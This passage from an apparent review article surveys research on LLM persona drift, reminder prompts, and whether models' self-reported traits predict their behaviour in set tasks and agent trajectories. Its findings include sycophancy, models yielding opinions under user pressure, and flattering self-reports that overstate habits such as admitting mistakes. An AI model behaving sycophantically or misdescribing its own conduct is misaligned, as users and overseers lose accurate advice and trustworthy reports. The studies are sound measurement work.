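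A model's final replies also depended on its partner. When different models debated, their final replies were 23.6% closer to each other on average than when each had debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. Debates between copies therefore end stably partly because the partner is a copy.

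### When and how to remind a model

When a model drifts from an assigned persona, a common remedy is to remind it of that persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with moderate or high levels of ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the latest exchange for ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

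Some reminders repeated the full persona description, while others briefly told the model to remember it. The researchers sent reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the symptom score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a second model checked which symptoms had changed and wrote a tailored instruction.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
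|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Brief reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Brief reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only when drift was detected did not work clearly better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The reminders' content mattered more than their timing, and the tailored instructions worked best. But those instructions targeted the symptoms that the same judges then scored, so some of the improvement may be specific to this scale.

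The effects were also short-lived. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between measurements when no reminder was given, and hardly changed on average when one was. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, which may explain why it had to be repeated.

Even without reminders, the decline was fastest early on. Of the 20 points lost, about 8 went between turns 4 and 8. The other 12 or so went after turn 8, at a fitted rate of 2.4 points per four turns.

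Leins and colleagues left out models with no assigned persona because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. That finding is only weak evidence that the default character is stable in general. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that judges see almost no ADHD symptoms in models with no persona, so the score can hardly fall, and a model could become gloomy or mystical without showing more symptoms of ADHD.

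A reminder can also supply the answer to the test. Ding and colleagues restored assistant-like answers with a short exchange, but that exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences. Asking the model afterwards about its favourite programming language mostly tests whether it follows that instruction.

### Why turn number explains little

The content of a conversation usually changes as it grows, so a graph of drift against turn number can make a change caused by content look like one caused by length. For example, a user seeking emotional support may describe a bad week in the second turn and a family crisis in the twelfth. If the model sounds less like an assistant in the twelfth turn, the reason may be the seriousness of the message, which might have had the same effect in the second turn.

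A model's character can also seem to drift because the topic gives it fewer chances to show a trait. A student with ADHD who moves from describing a lecture to talking about dinner may show fewer symptoms without having changed. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found that observers' ratings of personas drifted in free conversation but changed little when scripted questions kept returning to relevant tasks. For personas with high levels of ADHD, the script reduced the drift by 97%. The questions may have reinforced the personas or just given the models more chances to show them.

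Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. A model told to play a distressed person may escalate more quickly than a real person would, or stay on its assigned subject when a person would drift away from it. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three simulated users and having people check that the conversations seemed natural, but they had no human users. Their averages for late turns also include only conversations that lasted that long, which may differ from those that ended early.

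In self-chat the problem is greater because both speakers can change. If one copy becomes slightly more emotional, the other may respond in kind, and each reply makes the next more emotional. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy and mutual gratitude to messages made up mostly of symbols. Few human users would keep such an exchange going, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves with people.

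Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both removed one of these confounds by asking the same question at different points in a conversation. Ding and colleagues also used a filler control to separate the conversation's length from its content. They found an early shift that didn't grow, which is the best evidence here that length alone matters little for the default character.

The subject of a conversation is therefore a better guide than its length to whether a default personality score still applies. A score from isolated questions is more likely to describe a model accurately after thirty messages about a spreadsheet than after five about a bereavement. The score is less reliable for predicting how the model will talk about itself, since even a coding session can change that.

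## Self-reported traits against choices in set tasks

A model's questionnaire scores can stay nearly the same across languages and still fail to predict what it does. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found both in ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Each model's value profile on an English questionnaire correlated at 0.95 or more with its profile on a Chinese translation. But when the models chose between courses of action in English, the values behind their choices correlated at only 0.32 with the values they had reported.

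### Five measures of behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran a similar test with the Big Five. They gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and pursue goals) to 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then did tasks adapted from psychological experiments.

In the risk task, a card game, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards win points, how many lose points, and that a losing card ends the game. It then chooses how many to turn over. In the stereotyping task, based on the Implicit Association Test, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. For honesty, the model answers a factual question, states its confidence from 0 to 10, and then rates its confidence in the same answer again. This gives two measures,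 overconfidence (confidence compared with accuracy) and inconsistency (the difference between the two ratings). In the sycophancy task, the model gives a yes/no answer to a moral dilemma and then sees the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

Han and colleagues took the expected links between traits and behaviour from research on people. In the table, a plus means people higher in the trait tend to show more of the behaviour, and a question mark means the human evidence is unclear. The last row gives the share of the models' results that had the expected sign.

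| Behaviour | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | + | − | + | − | ? | − |
| Stereotyping | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Inconsistent confidence | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| Overconfidence | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Sycophancy | − | ? | + | + | + | + |
| Models' agreement | 50% | 52% | 58% | 62% | 45% | 55% |

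Each model answered 27 times, with three system messages, three temperatures and three repeats. For each model and each behaviour, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression:

behaviour = *a* + *b*₁ × openness + … + *b*₆ × self-regulation + prompt effect + temperature effect + noise

The prompt and temperature effects allow the average behaviour to differ between those settings. The researchers then checked whether each *b* had the expected sign, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For all six traits, the confidence interval for the share with the expected sign included 50%. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the expected sign.

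The larger models did somewhat better. Links between self-reported traits and task choices had the expected sign 43–50% of the time in the smaller Llama and Qwen models, compared with 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. Qwen was also the only family in which every trait had the expected link with inconsistent confidence, although most of those links were too weak to be significant.

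### Differences within a model and between models

The percentages come from a separate regression for each model, so they show whether a model behaves differently in the runs where it reports more of a trait, whereas the human research compares different people. Suppose one model always scores 4.5 for agreeableness and always gives way to the user, while another always scores 3.0 and never does. The questionnaire would correctly predict which is more sycophantic, but a regression on either model alone would find nothing, because its score never varies. Real scores vary a little between runs, but the questionnaire and the task are separate requests, so much of that variation is noise unrelated to what the model does in the task. Agreement near 50% is therefore weak evidence that scores can't predict how models differ in behavior.

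Han and colleagues also report regressions that pool all 12 models, so the results can reflect differences between models. Of the 27 non-zero coefficients with a clear expected sign, 16 (59%) have that sign, which could easily happen by chance. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest link between self-reported traits and choices.

Researchers can overcome the lack of variation by assigning models a personality. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three styles of prompt, but sycophancy changed little or inconsistently. A persona high in self-regulation raised the self-reports but had no detectable effect on the card game. However, these tests compared each persona with the default model, which already describes itself as agreeable and has little room to become more agreeable. Han, Kwon and Gratch instead compared agreeable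 agents with disagreeable ones in their negotiation experiment, and the agreeable agents gave up far more of the refund.

### Replies to everyday requests

Card games are far from what most users ask of a model. Song and colleagues instead used the probabilities models assigned to prewritten replies to ordinary queries. These probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.26 with scores on the long BFI, 0.11 with scores on the ten-item BFI, and about 0.3 with scores on a questionnaire about ten values.

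The Big Five results for single models mean little, because a random order of five traits often produces a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. Qwen3 235B, which did best in the five tasks, also had the highest Big Five correlation, at 0.90 with the long BFI, but its correlation with the short BFI was 0.05.

Reply length distorts the trait scores on this measure, because a long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever trait it expresses. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for length, and the two questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the reply probabilities.

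They also checked whether the replies could reveal a link between questionnaire scores and choices. In the human data behind the test, people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to traits. The same replies therefore showed a link in people that was weak or absent in models.

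One likely reason is that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in the models' BFI answers, but no more of the variation in the reply probabilities than a random grouping would. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to hide the trait, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the rewritten items, the trait explained 24% of the variation in answers, and the answers agreed more closely with the reply probabilities. Much of the consistency in the original answers may therefore come from models recognising which items belong together.

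Contreras tested a different explanation, that human traits are the wrong ones to ask models about. Contreras derived five traits from items written for language models, then collected 2,500 replies from the same 25 models, using 20 prompts that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the estimated correlation between self-report and human ratings if neither contained random error.

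| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | – |

Unlike the single-model regressions, this design directly tests whether a questionnaire can tell models apart. The questionnaire couldn't do so for guardedness, because the models' self-descriptions didn't match the ratings from people and judges, who largely agreed on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the partial exception, although self-reported verbosity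 hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

With 25 models, the results for single traits are imprecise. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average of 0.09 is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For responsiveness, self-reports matched LLM judges' ratings much better than they matched people's, so a study that relied only on LLM judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

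### Reported values and chosen actions

Huang, Qin and colleagues studied values instead of traits. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and family, and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write actions that expressed each of ten values. In one example, a separated parent is upset that their son will meet the father's new partner. The model can choose to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or appeal to family traditions. They counted how often each model chose each value across 15,000 questions (a tenth of them for Grok 4) and compared the counts with the model's questionnaire answers.

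The correlation of 0.32 between reported and chosen values is close to the 0.41 found for 47 people who took the same two tests. With only ten values per profile, a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. On the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlations with the other models averaged 0.70, while every other pair exceeded 0.85. Someone using the questionnaire to pick a model would have seen a difference that did not appear in the choices.

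The options may explain part of this. Insisting on being consulted expresses power, but it may also be poor advice, and a model could reject it for that reason. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, which suggests that some options were better than others by almost anyone's standards. If so, the choices reflect the quality of the advice as well as the chooser's values.

### What users notice

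In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each with a task, such as interviewing candidates or planning a trip, and an instruction to be extremely high or low in one Big Five trait. Each chatbot took three personality questionnaires. One person then completed the task with it and rated its personality on a 15-item scale.

The three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85. They correlated much less with users' ratings, except on agreeableness.

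| Trait | All chatbots | Social support | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The task evidently affects how easily users recognise some traits. In social support, users gave chatbots instructed to be high or low in conscientiousness almost the same rating, 3.93 and 3.97 out of 5. Listening to someone's troubles gives a chatbot few opportunities to be disorganised. Disagreeable chatbots, however, were easy to recognise in every task.

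The design makes the correlations lower than they could be. Each chatbot had only one rater, so differences between raters add noise. Only a fifth of the chatbots had an instruction about any given trait, so the rest varied on it incidentally.

Self-reports also hardly predicted how much people liked using the chatbot, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.17. Users' ratings of its personality predicted this much better, and perceived conscientiousness correlated at 0.76 with satisfaction in travel planning. But the same person gave both ratings, and someone who enjoys a conversation may rate everything about the chatbot more favourably.

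### How much a questionnaire should predict

People's answers predict their actions imperfectly too. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which people's real moral decisions often differed from their answers about hypothetical ones, and their opinions about eating meat correlated only weakly with eating it. Expecting a model's score to predict a single choice would be unfair when a person's score can't. But this objection doesn't apply to Song and colleagues' result, because the questionnaires did predict people's preferences among the same replies.

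Human links between traits and behaviour may also be the wrong standard for models. A model trained to be pleasant and to correct users' mistakes could be agreeable without being sycophantic. But if models have their own links, these should recur across groups of models. The coefficients that Han and colleagues report for small and large models have the same sign in only 12 of 28 cases, excluding two where a coefficient rounds to zero. More agreeable self-reports went with significantly less sycophancy among the small models and significantly more among the large ones. Most of the other coefficients are too uncertain for their signs to mean much, but they don't support a common rule.

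Other researchers matched the questions to the behaviour, so they did not have to rely on links between traits and behaviour found in humans. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements on four traits into situations that called for a decision. Self-reports still often failed to predict which of the 25 models would show more of a trait.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) predicted behaviour more successfully by asking models about specific intentions. When the questions and the task were in the same session, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, and roughly ten times better than Big Five scores did. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but hardly changed for implicit bias and honesty. The same-session result for sycophancy may only reflect the model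 staying consistent with an answer still in its context. The results for implicit bias and honesty are the best evidence here that a self-report can predict behaviour in a fresh chat, if the questions are about that behaviour.

The remaining defence is aggregation, since a score should predict an average over many acts better than it predicts one. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and a single act, and *c* the average correlation between acts. The correlation between the score and the average of *n* acts is then

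*R* = *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

If *r* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.2, *R* rises to 0.25 with five acts and 0.31 with 20, but never exceeds 0.34. If *r* is zero, *R* stays at zero however many acts are averaged, because averaging only reduces noise.

This argument applies most strongly to the card game, where each result is a single number. It applies little to Huang, Qin and colleagues, who averaged thousands of choices per model and still found a correlation of only 0.32. Contreras estimates that removing the remaining random error would raise the correlation to 0.71 for verbosity but leave it between −0.18 and 0.26 for the other four traits. This correction can't make up for having only 20 prompts, so a wider range of situations might still reveal a link. Records of agents' work cover such a range, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses them to measure the same gap between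 self-reports and behavior.

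## Traits read from the recorded work of agents

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Many benchmark developers publish trajectories along with benchmark scores, so researchers can look for traits in work that agents did for other purposes, without asking the models about themselves.

Two studies from September 2026 looked for traits in agents' work. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* used public records from many sources, while in *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had every model do the same tasks under the same conditions.

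| | Public records | AgentHabit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 27,803 | 4,644 |
| Models | 80 | 18 |
| Tasks | 12 types, mostly technical | 86 everyday tasks |
| Harnesses | 50 | 1 |
| Measures of behaviour | 318 features of actions and wording | 23 working habits |
| Self-report for comparison | Big Five Inventory | Questions about the same 23 habits |

### Correcting for task and harness

The public-records study started with 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. The researchers removed unsuitable runs, such as those by models built for a single task. They also removed models that appeared in only one type of task. They then kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 runs. Just over half of these still come from two collections from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

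The researchers described what each agent did and how it wrote. To describe the actions, they had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read every step, pick out up to three short quotations and assign each to one of ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning or executing. They calculated 211 features from these labels, including how often a behaviour occurs, what tends to follow it and whether it comes early or late in a run.

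To analyze the writing, they removed code and terminal output and ran the remaining text through LIWC-22, which counts words by category. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* gives the example of a "body" category, which includes words such as "nose", "hips" and "skin". LIWC-22 added 107 features, for a total of 318.

The raw values aren't comparable, because the models did different tasks in different harnesses. The researchers therefore fitted this equation to each feature:

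value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They then subtracted the task and harness effects from each run, and added back the average of those effects to keep the original scale.

Suppose harness X includes an instruction to plan at every step and harness Y doesn't. Model A ran only in X and stated a plan in 50% of its steps. Model B ran only in Y and stated a plan in 35% of its steps. Model C ran in both and stated a plan in 45% of its steps in X and 25% in Y, so X seems to add 20 percentage points. Without those 20 points, A would have stated a plan in 30% of its steps, less often than B.

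The comparison between A and B depends entirely on C. The researchers dropped harnesses that only one model had used, because they could not separate the harness's effect from the model's.

The equation also assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If X adds 35 points to A's planning but only 20 to C's, the correction leaves 15 points of the harness effect in A's score. Checking this requires running the same models in several harnesses, but 12 of the 21 sources used only one.

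### From 318 features to 79

Each feature then had to pass three tests. The first was stability. For each model and task type, the researchers split the runs into two random halves and averaged the feature in each half. They correlated the two sets of averages and corrected the result, *r*, for the smaller number of runs in a half:

stability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Features needed a stability of at least 0.70, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the halves. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.

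The second test was whether models kept their rank order from one type of task to another. For each feature, the researchers correlated the models' averages between each pair of task types, then averaged the correlations. They kept the 118 features that averaged at least 0.30, a minimum they chose because people's behaviour rarely correlates more strongly than that across situations. Some of the correlations are very rough, because a pair of task types needed only four models in common to count.

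The third test was how much of the remaining variation lay between models:

model share = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model)

A minimum of 0.10 left 79 features, 31 about actions and 48 about wording. The table shows some of them.

| Feature | Stability | Consistency across tasks | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
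| Share of behaviour labelled planning | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Negations | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Positive emotion words | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Share of behaviour labelled retrieval | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

A model share of 0.10 means that 90% of the remaining variation lies between runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence about the model. Averaging over runs improves reliability, as it does with people. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, with runs in place of items, gives a reliability of 0.77 for an average over 30 runs and 0.90 for 81. The weaker of the 79 features therefore describe how a model tends to work over many jobs but predict its next job poorly.

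The tests also removed three-quarters of the features, including 139 that failed the stability test. The study therefore shows that models have some stable traits as agents, but not that most of their behaviour is stable.

### The six factors

The researchers used factor analysis on the 79 features and found two groups among the features of actions and four among the features of wording.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | High scorers | Low scorers |
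|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
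| Energetic | Narrates its checks in the first person, with positive interjections | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

Some of the factor names are misleading. A "responsible" model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, but may still leave the job unfinished. The "talkative" factor measures sentence form rather than length.

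The planful factor is also narrower than it looks. It largely measures how often a model states a plan, because many of its features overlap by design. For example, a model that states a plan in 90% of its steps will usually also state one after an evaluation, after a decision and after another plan. Some developers withhold their models' raw reasoning, so a plan that appears only there isn't counted. This might be one reason why most OpenAI models scored below average.

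The labels are uncertain. When a person independently labelled 56 steps, their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-OSS-120B (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.30. It was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the behaviours behind the first two factors. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps, while the person found it in 11. The stability test would not detect a consistent labelling error.

To check whether the factors depended on one type of task, the researchers left out each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the analysis. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, almost unchanged. The absolutist factor was the least stable. It disappeared when they left out dialogue tasks and changed considerably when they left out software engineering. They didn't do the same with models or model families, so a different group of models might produce different factors.

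The published scores also seem to include an accidental retest, because Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a date in its name and once without. The scores are in standard deviations, and two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 on the first five factors, but on the absolutist factor one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. If both entries are the same model, its scores were moderately repeatable on the first five factors but not on the absolutist factor.

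Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), but less energetic (−0.53) and less "responsible" (−0.68), so a profile of one version may not fit the next. More planful models also succeeded more often (0.38). The researchers conclude that planning helps, but newer models may plan more and succeed more without one causing the other.

### Comparison with Big Five scores

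The researchers matched four of the factors to Big Five traits: planful and deliberate to conscientiousness, responsible to agreeableness, and energetic to extraversion. None of the four correlations was statistically significant. The table shows the three with published p-values, along with intervals calculated from those figures.

| Factor and self-reported trait | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
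|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic and extraversion | 0.07 | 0.58 | −0.18 to 0.31 |
| Planful and conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.13 to 0.35 |
| Responsible and agreeableness | −0.20 | 0.11 | −0.42 to 0.05 |

The correlations averaged 0.11 in size across all 30 combinations of factor and trait. The researchers compare this with a correlation of about 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour.

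How much these results can rule out depends on how many models took the questionnaire. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* doesn't give that number, even in its appendix, but the p-values imply it. The test of a correlation *r* from *n* models uses

*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

A p-value of 0.58 corresponds to a *t* of about 0.56. With *r* = 0.07, that gives an *n* of about 65, and the other two pairs give the same answer.

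The interval comes from the Fisher transformation, which makes the error in a correlation roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3)

For *r* = 0.07, *z* is also 0.07 and the standard error is 0.127. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.18 to 0.32, which converts back to correlations of −0.18 to 0.31.

The human correlation of 0.30 falls just inside that interval, so the result for extraversion alone doesn't rule out a link as strong as the one in people. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 65 models would still fail to reach significance about one time in three.

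The three pairs together are stronger evidence. Their average is almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.14 if their errors are independent. Across all 30 combinations, the average size is 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected by chance with 65 models.

These intervals are probably too narrow because the panel includes many closely related models. If the 65 models provided only as much information as 40 unrelated ones, the interval for extraversion would widen to between −0.25 and 0.37.

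A correlation can also be weak because the questionnaire barely distinguishes the models, as Zierahn and colleagues found with the Big Five. Suppose the reliability for telling models apart is 0.3 for the BFI and 0.8 for a behavioural factor. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.30 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15. Low reliability would explain part of the weak correlation, but the BFI score would still be of little use to someone choosing an agent.

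The match between traits and behaviours is also loose. Writing "Great, let me check" is only one possible sign of extraversion, and a coding agent has few opportunities to show others. The result is good evidence that Big Five scores don't predict these habits of work and wording. It is weaker evidence that they don't predict other behaviour, although models' choices in set tasks had shown a similar gap between scores and behaviour.

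### Twenty-three habits on everyday tasks

Song, Yang and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can do well in several ways, on subjects such as travel planning, personal finance and recipes. Each of the 18 models did all 86 tasks three times. Every agent had the same instructions and could search the web, run Python code, question the user and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, who shared private information when asked and could request up to two revisions.

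To decide what to measure, they first ran eight models on 17 other tasks. Three of the researchers and three language models read all 408 runs and proposed 716 differences in behaviour, which the team merged into 23 "axes". Each axis has a few possible labels. When information is missing, for example, an agent can:

- ask for it and wait
- answer and ask at the same time
- continue and state its assumptions
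- continue without stating them
- leave out the part that depends on it.

An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled every run on every axis without knowing which model had produced it. A model's profile is the percentage of its runs that received each label.

The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often did not. Claude models tended to suggest several next steps after an answer, and Qwen models more often suggested none. These results are easier to use than a conscientiousness score, because a user who needs to know what a travel plan assumes can look up which models tend to state their assumptions.

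The judge agreed with the majority label from three human annotators in 83.5% of cases, excluding the 7% in which all three chose different labels. Pairs of annotators agreed in 63% of cases on average, so some of the habits are hard even for people to classify.

### Recognising a model from its habits

The researchers tested whether profiles held across tasks by trying to recognise each model from its profile. They built a profile of each model from a random set of tasks, then looked for its closest match among profiles built from the remaining tasks. They repeated this 1,000 times for each set size.

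| Tasks in the first set | Matched to the same model | Matched to the same family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 63.8% |
| 9 (10%) | 80.2% | 98.9% |
| 43 (50%) | 89.9% | 100% |

A random guess would identify the right model at most about 7% of the time. With nine tasks, nearly all the errors were mix-ups between related models, such as two Qwen models.

The researchers also measured the distance between profiles. For each axis, they calculated how much of one label distribution would have to move to match the other, then averaged over the axes. A model's profiles from two halves of the tasks were 0.089 apart on average, whereas the full profiles of two different models were about 0.20 apart. However, a model can be recognized even if only some of its habits are distinctive, so recognition doesn't show that all 23 are stable.

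Instructions changed some habits of the small model Gemma 4 12B, but training it on another model's work had little effect. Telling Gemma to adopt the rarest behaviour on each axis raised the average frequency of those behaviours from 3.3% to 21.5%. The use of decorative symbols rose from 3% to 97%, but an instruction about how to handle missing information had no effect. The researchers then trained Gemma on work by Claude Opus 5. This did not bring its profile closer to Opus's by a statistically significant amount, and the trained versions remained very similar to the original Gemma.

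These experiments suggest that many of the habits come from the model, not just its instructions. But every profile comes from a single harness, so a model that rarely searches the web in that harness might search often in one that encourages it.

The simulated user also adds uncertainty. Human raters gave its messages an average of 4.55 out of 5 for naturalness, but natural messages can still differ from how real users would react. Several axes depend on the user's reactions. For instance, an agent can only show how it admits mistakes if the user criticises its work.

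Unlike AgentHabit, the public-records study covers many harnesses and didn't rely on one simulated user throughout. But the researchers couldn't choose which model did which task in which harness, so they had to correct statistically for differences that AgentHabit avoided by giving every model the same conditions.

The studies also differ in how easily researchers could extend them to other languages. Four of the six factors in the public-records study rely on English word lists. The talkative factor, for example, counts articles and pronouns, but Korean and Japanese have no articles and their speakers often leave pronouns out. A judge could apply the AgentHabit labels to work in any language, because a habit such as asking a question before answering is the same in Korean as in English. Researchers would still have to check that the judge applies the labels the same way in each language.

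### Asking models about their habits

Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each of the 23 habits. The options were the judge's labels in plain words, and the models were told to choose what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in different orders.

A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst at 34.8%.

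Questions about specific habits may predict an agent's behaviour better than Big Five questions because they describe the behaviour that researchers will count. Researchers then don't have to guess how a broad trait such as extraversion would affect an agent's work on a spreadsheet. Questions about habits also describe situations that agents meet, which many Big Five items do not.

Broad concepts are also harder to observe. When judges rated a separate set of runs on ten human values instead of the 23 habits, a classifier could tell two models apart 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the habits. Judges also agreed less about the values: chance-corrected agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the habits.

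The two results for self-report aren't directly comparable, though. The Big Five correlations measure whether a questionnaire can tell models apart, while the 50.9% figure measures whether a model picks the right description of itself, which is easy if the description fits nearly every model. For example, every model always answered that it tailors its work to the user's circumstances, and 96% of the observed behaviour on that axis fitted the description. That counts as a success for self-report but doesn't show how the models differ.

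To check whether the answers described each model in particular, the researchers also compared them with the behaviour of the other 13 models. The match was 48.7%, only 2.2 points lower than with the model's own behaviour. Across the 14 models, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −4 to 8 points, which includes zero. The answers therefore mostly described what assistants in general do. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the axes and that of the other models on 31.8%.

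The answers were also much more uniform than the behaviour, as these examples show.

| Habit | Share of answers | Share of observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when revising | 96% | 23% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after a first answer | 91% | 16% |
| Qualifies its main conclusion | 100% | 31% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
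| Doesn't visibly check its first result | 76% | 60% |

A good assistant should have the first four habits, so the models may have described good conduct despite the instructions. That explanation doesn't fit the last row, where the models admitted to an unflattering habit in most answers.

This uniformity made the answers a poor guide to how often a habit occurs. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the answers scored 0.479 for similarity to the observed behaviour, while random answers would score 0.581. Suppose a model shows three behaviours in 50%, 30% and 20% of its runs. If its answers always named the first, they would correctly identify its most common behaviour but score only 0.5 for similarity, whereas answers split evenly among the three would score 0.83 without showing which was most common.

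A model's answers to specific questions are easier to check than its Big Five scores. If a model says it admits mistakes, a developer can read 50 of its revisions to see whether that's true, but there is no equally direct way to check an extraversion score of 3.8.

### Temperament and consistency

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, also tried to measure how models behave instead of how they describe themselves, but chose four traits in advance: reactivity to changes in context, compliance, sociality and resilience under stress. Jeong calls these traits temperament because they concern how an agent reacts. The study measured them in ten small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using set scenarios without tools.

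Compliance split into two behaviours, following a format (such as writing exactly three sentences) and giving up an opinion over five turns of increasing pressure from the user. The correlation between the two was 0.002 across the nine instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 8B followed formats best and never changed its opinion, while Gemma 2 9B followed them almost as well but gave up its opinion in every scenario.

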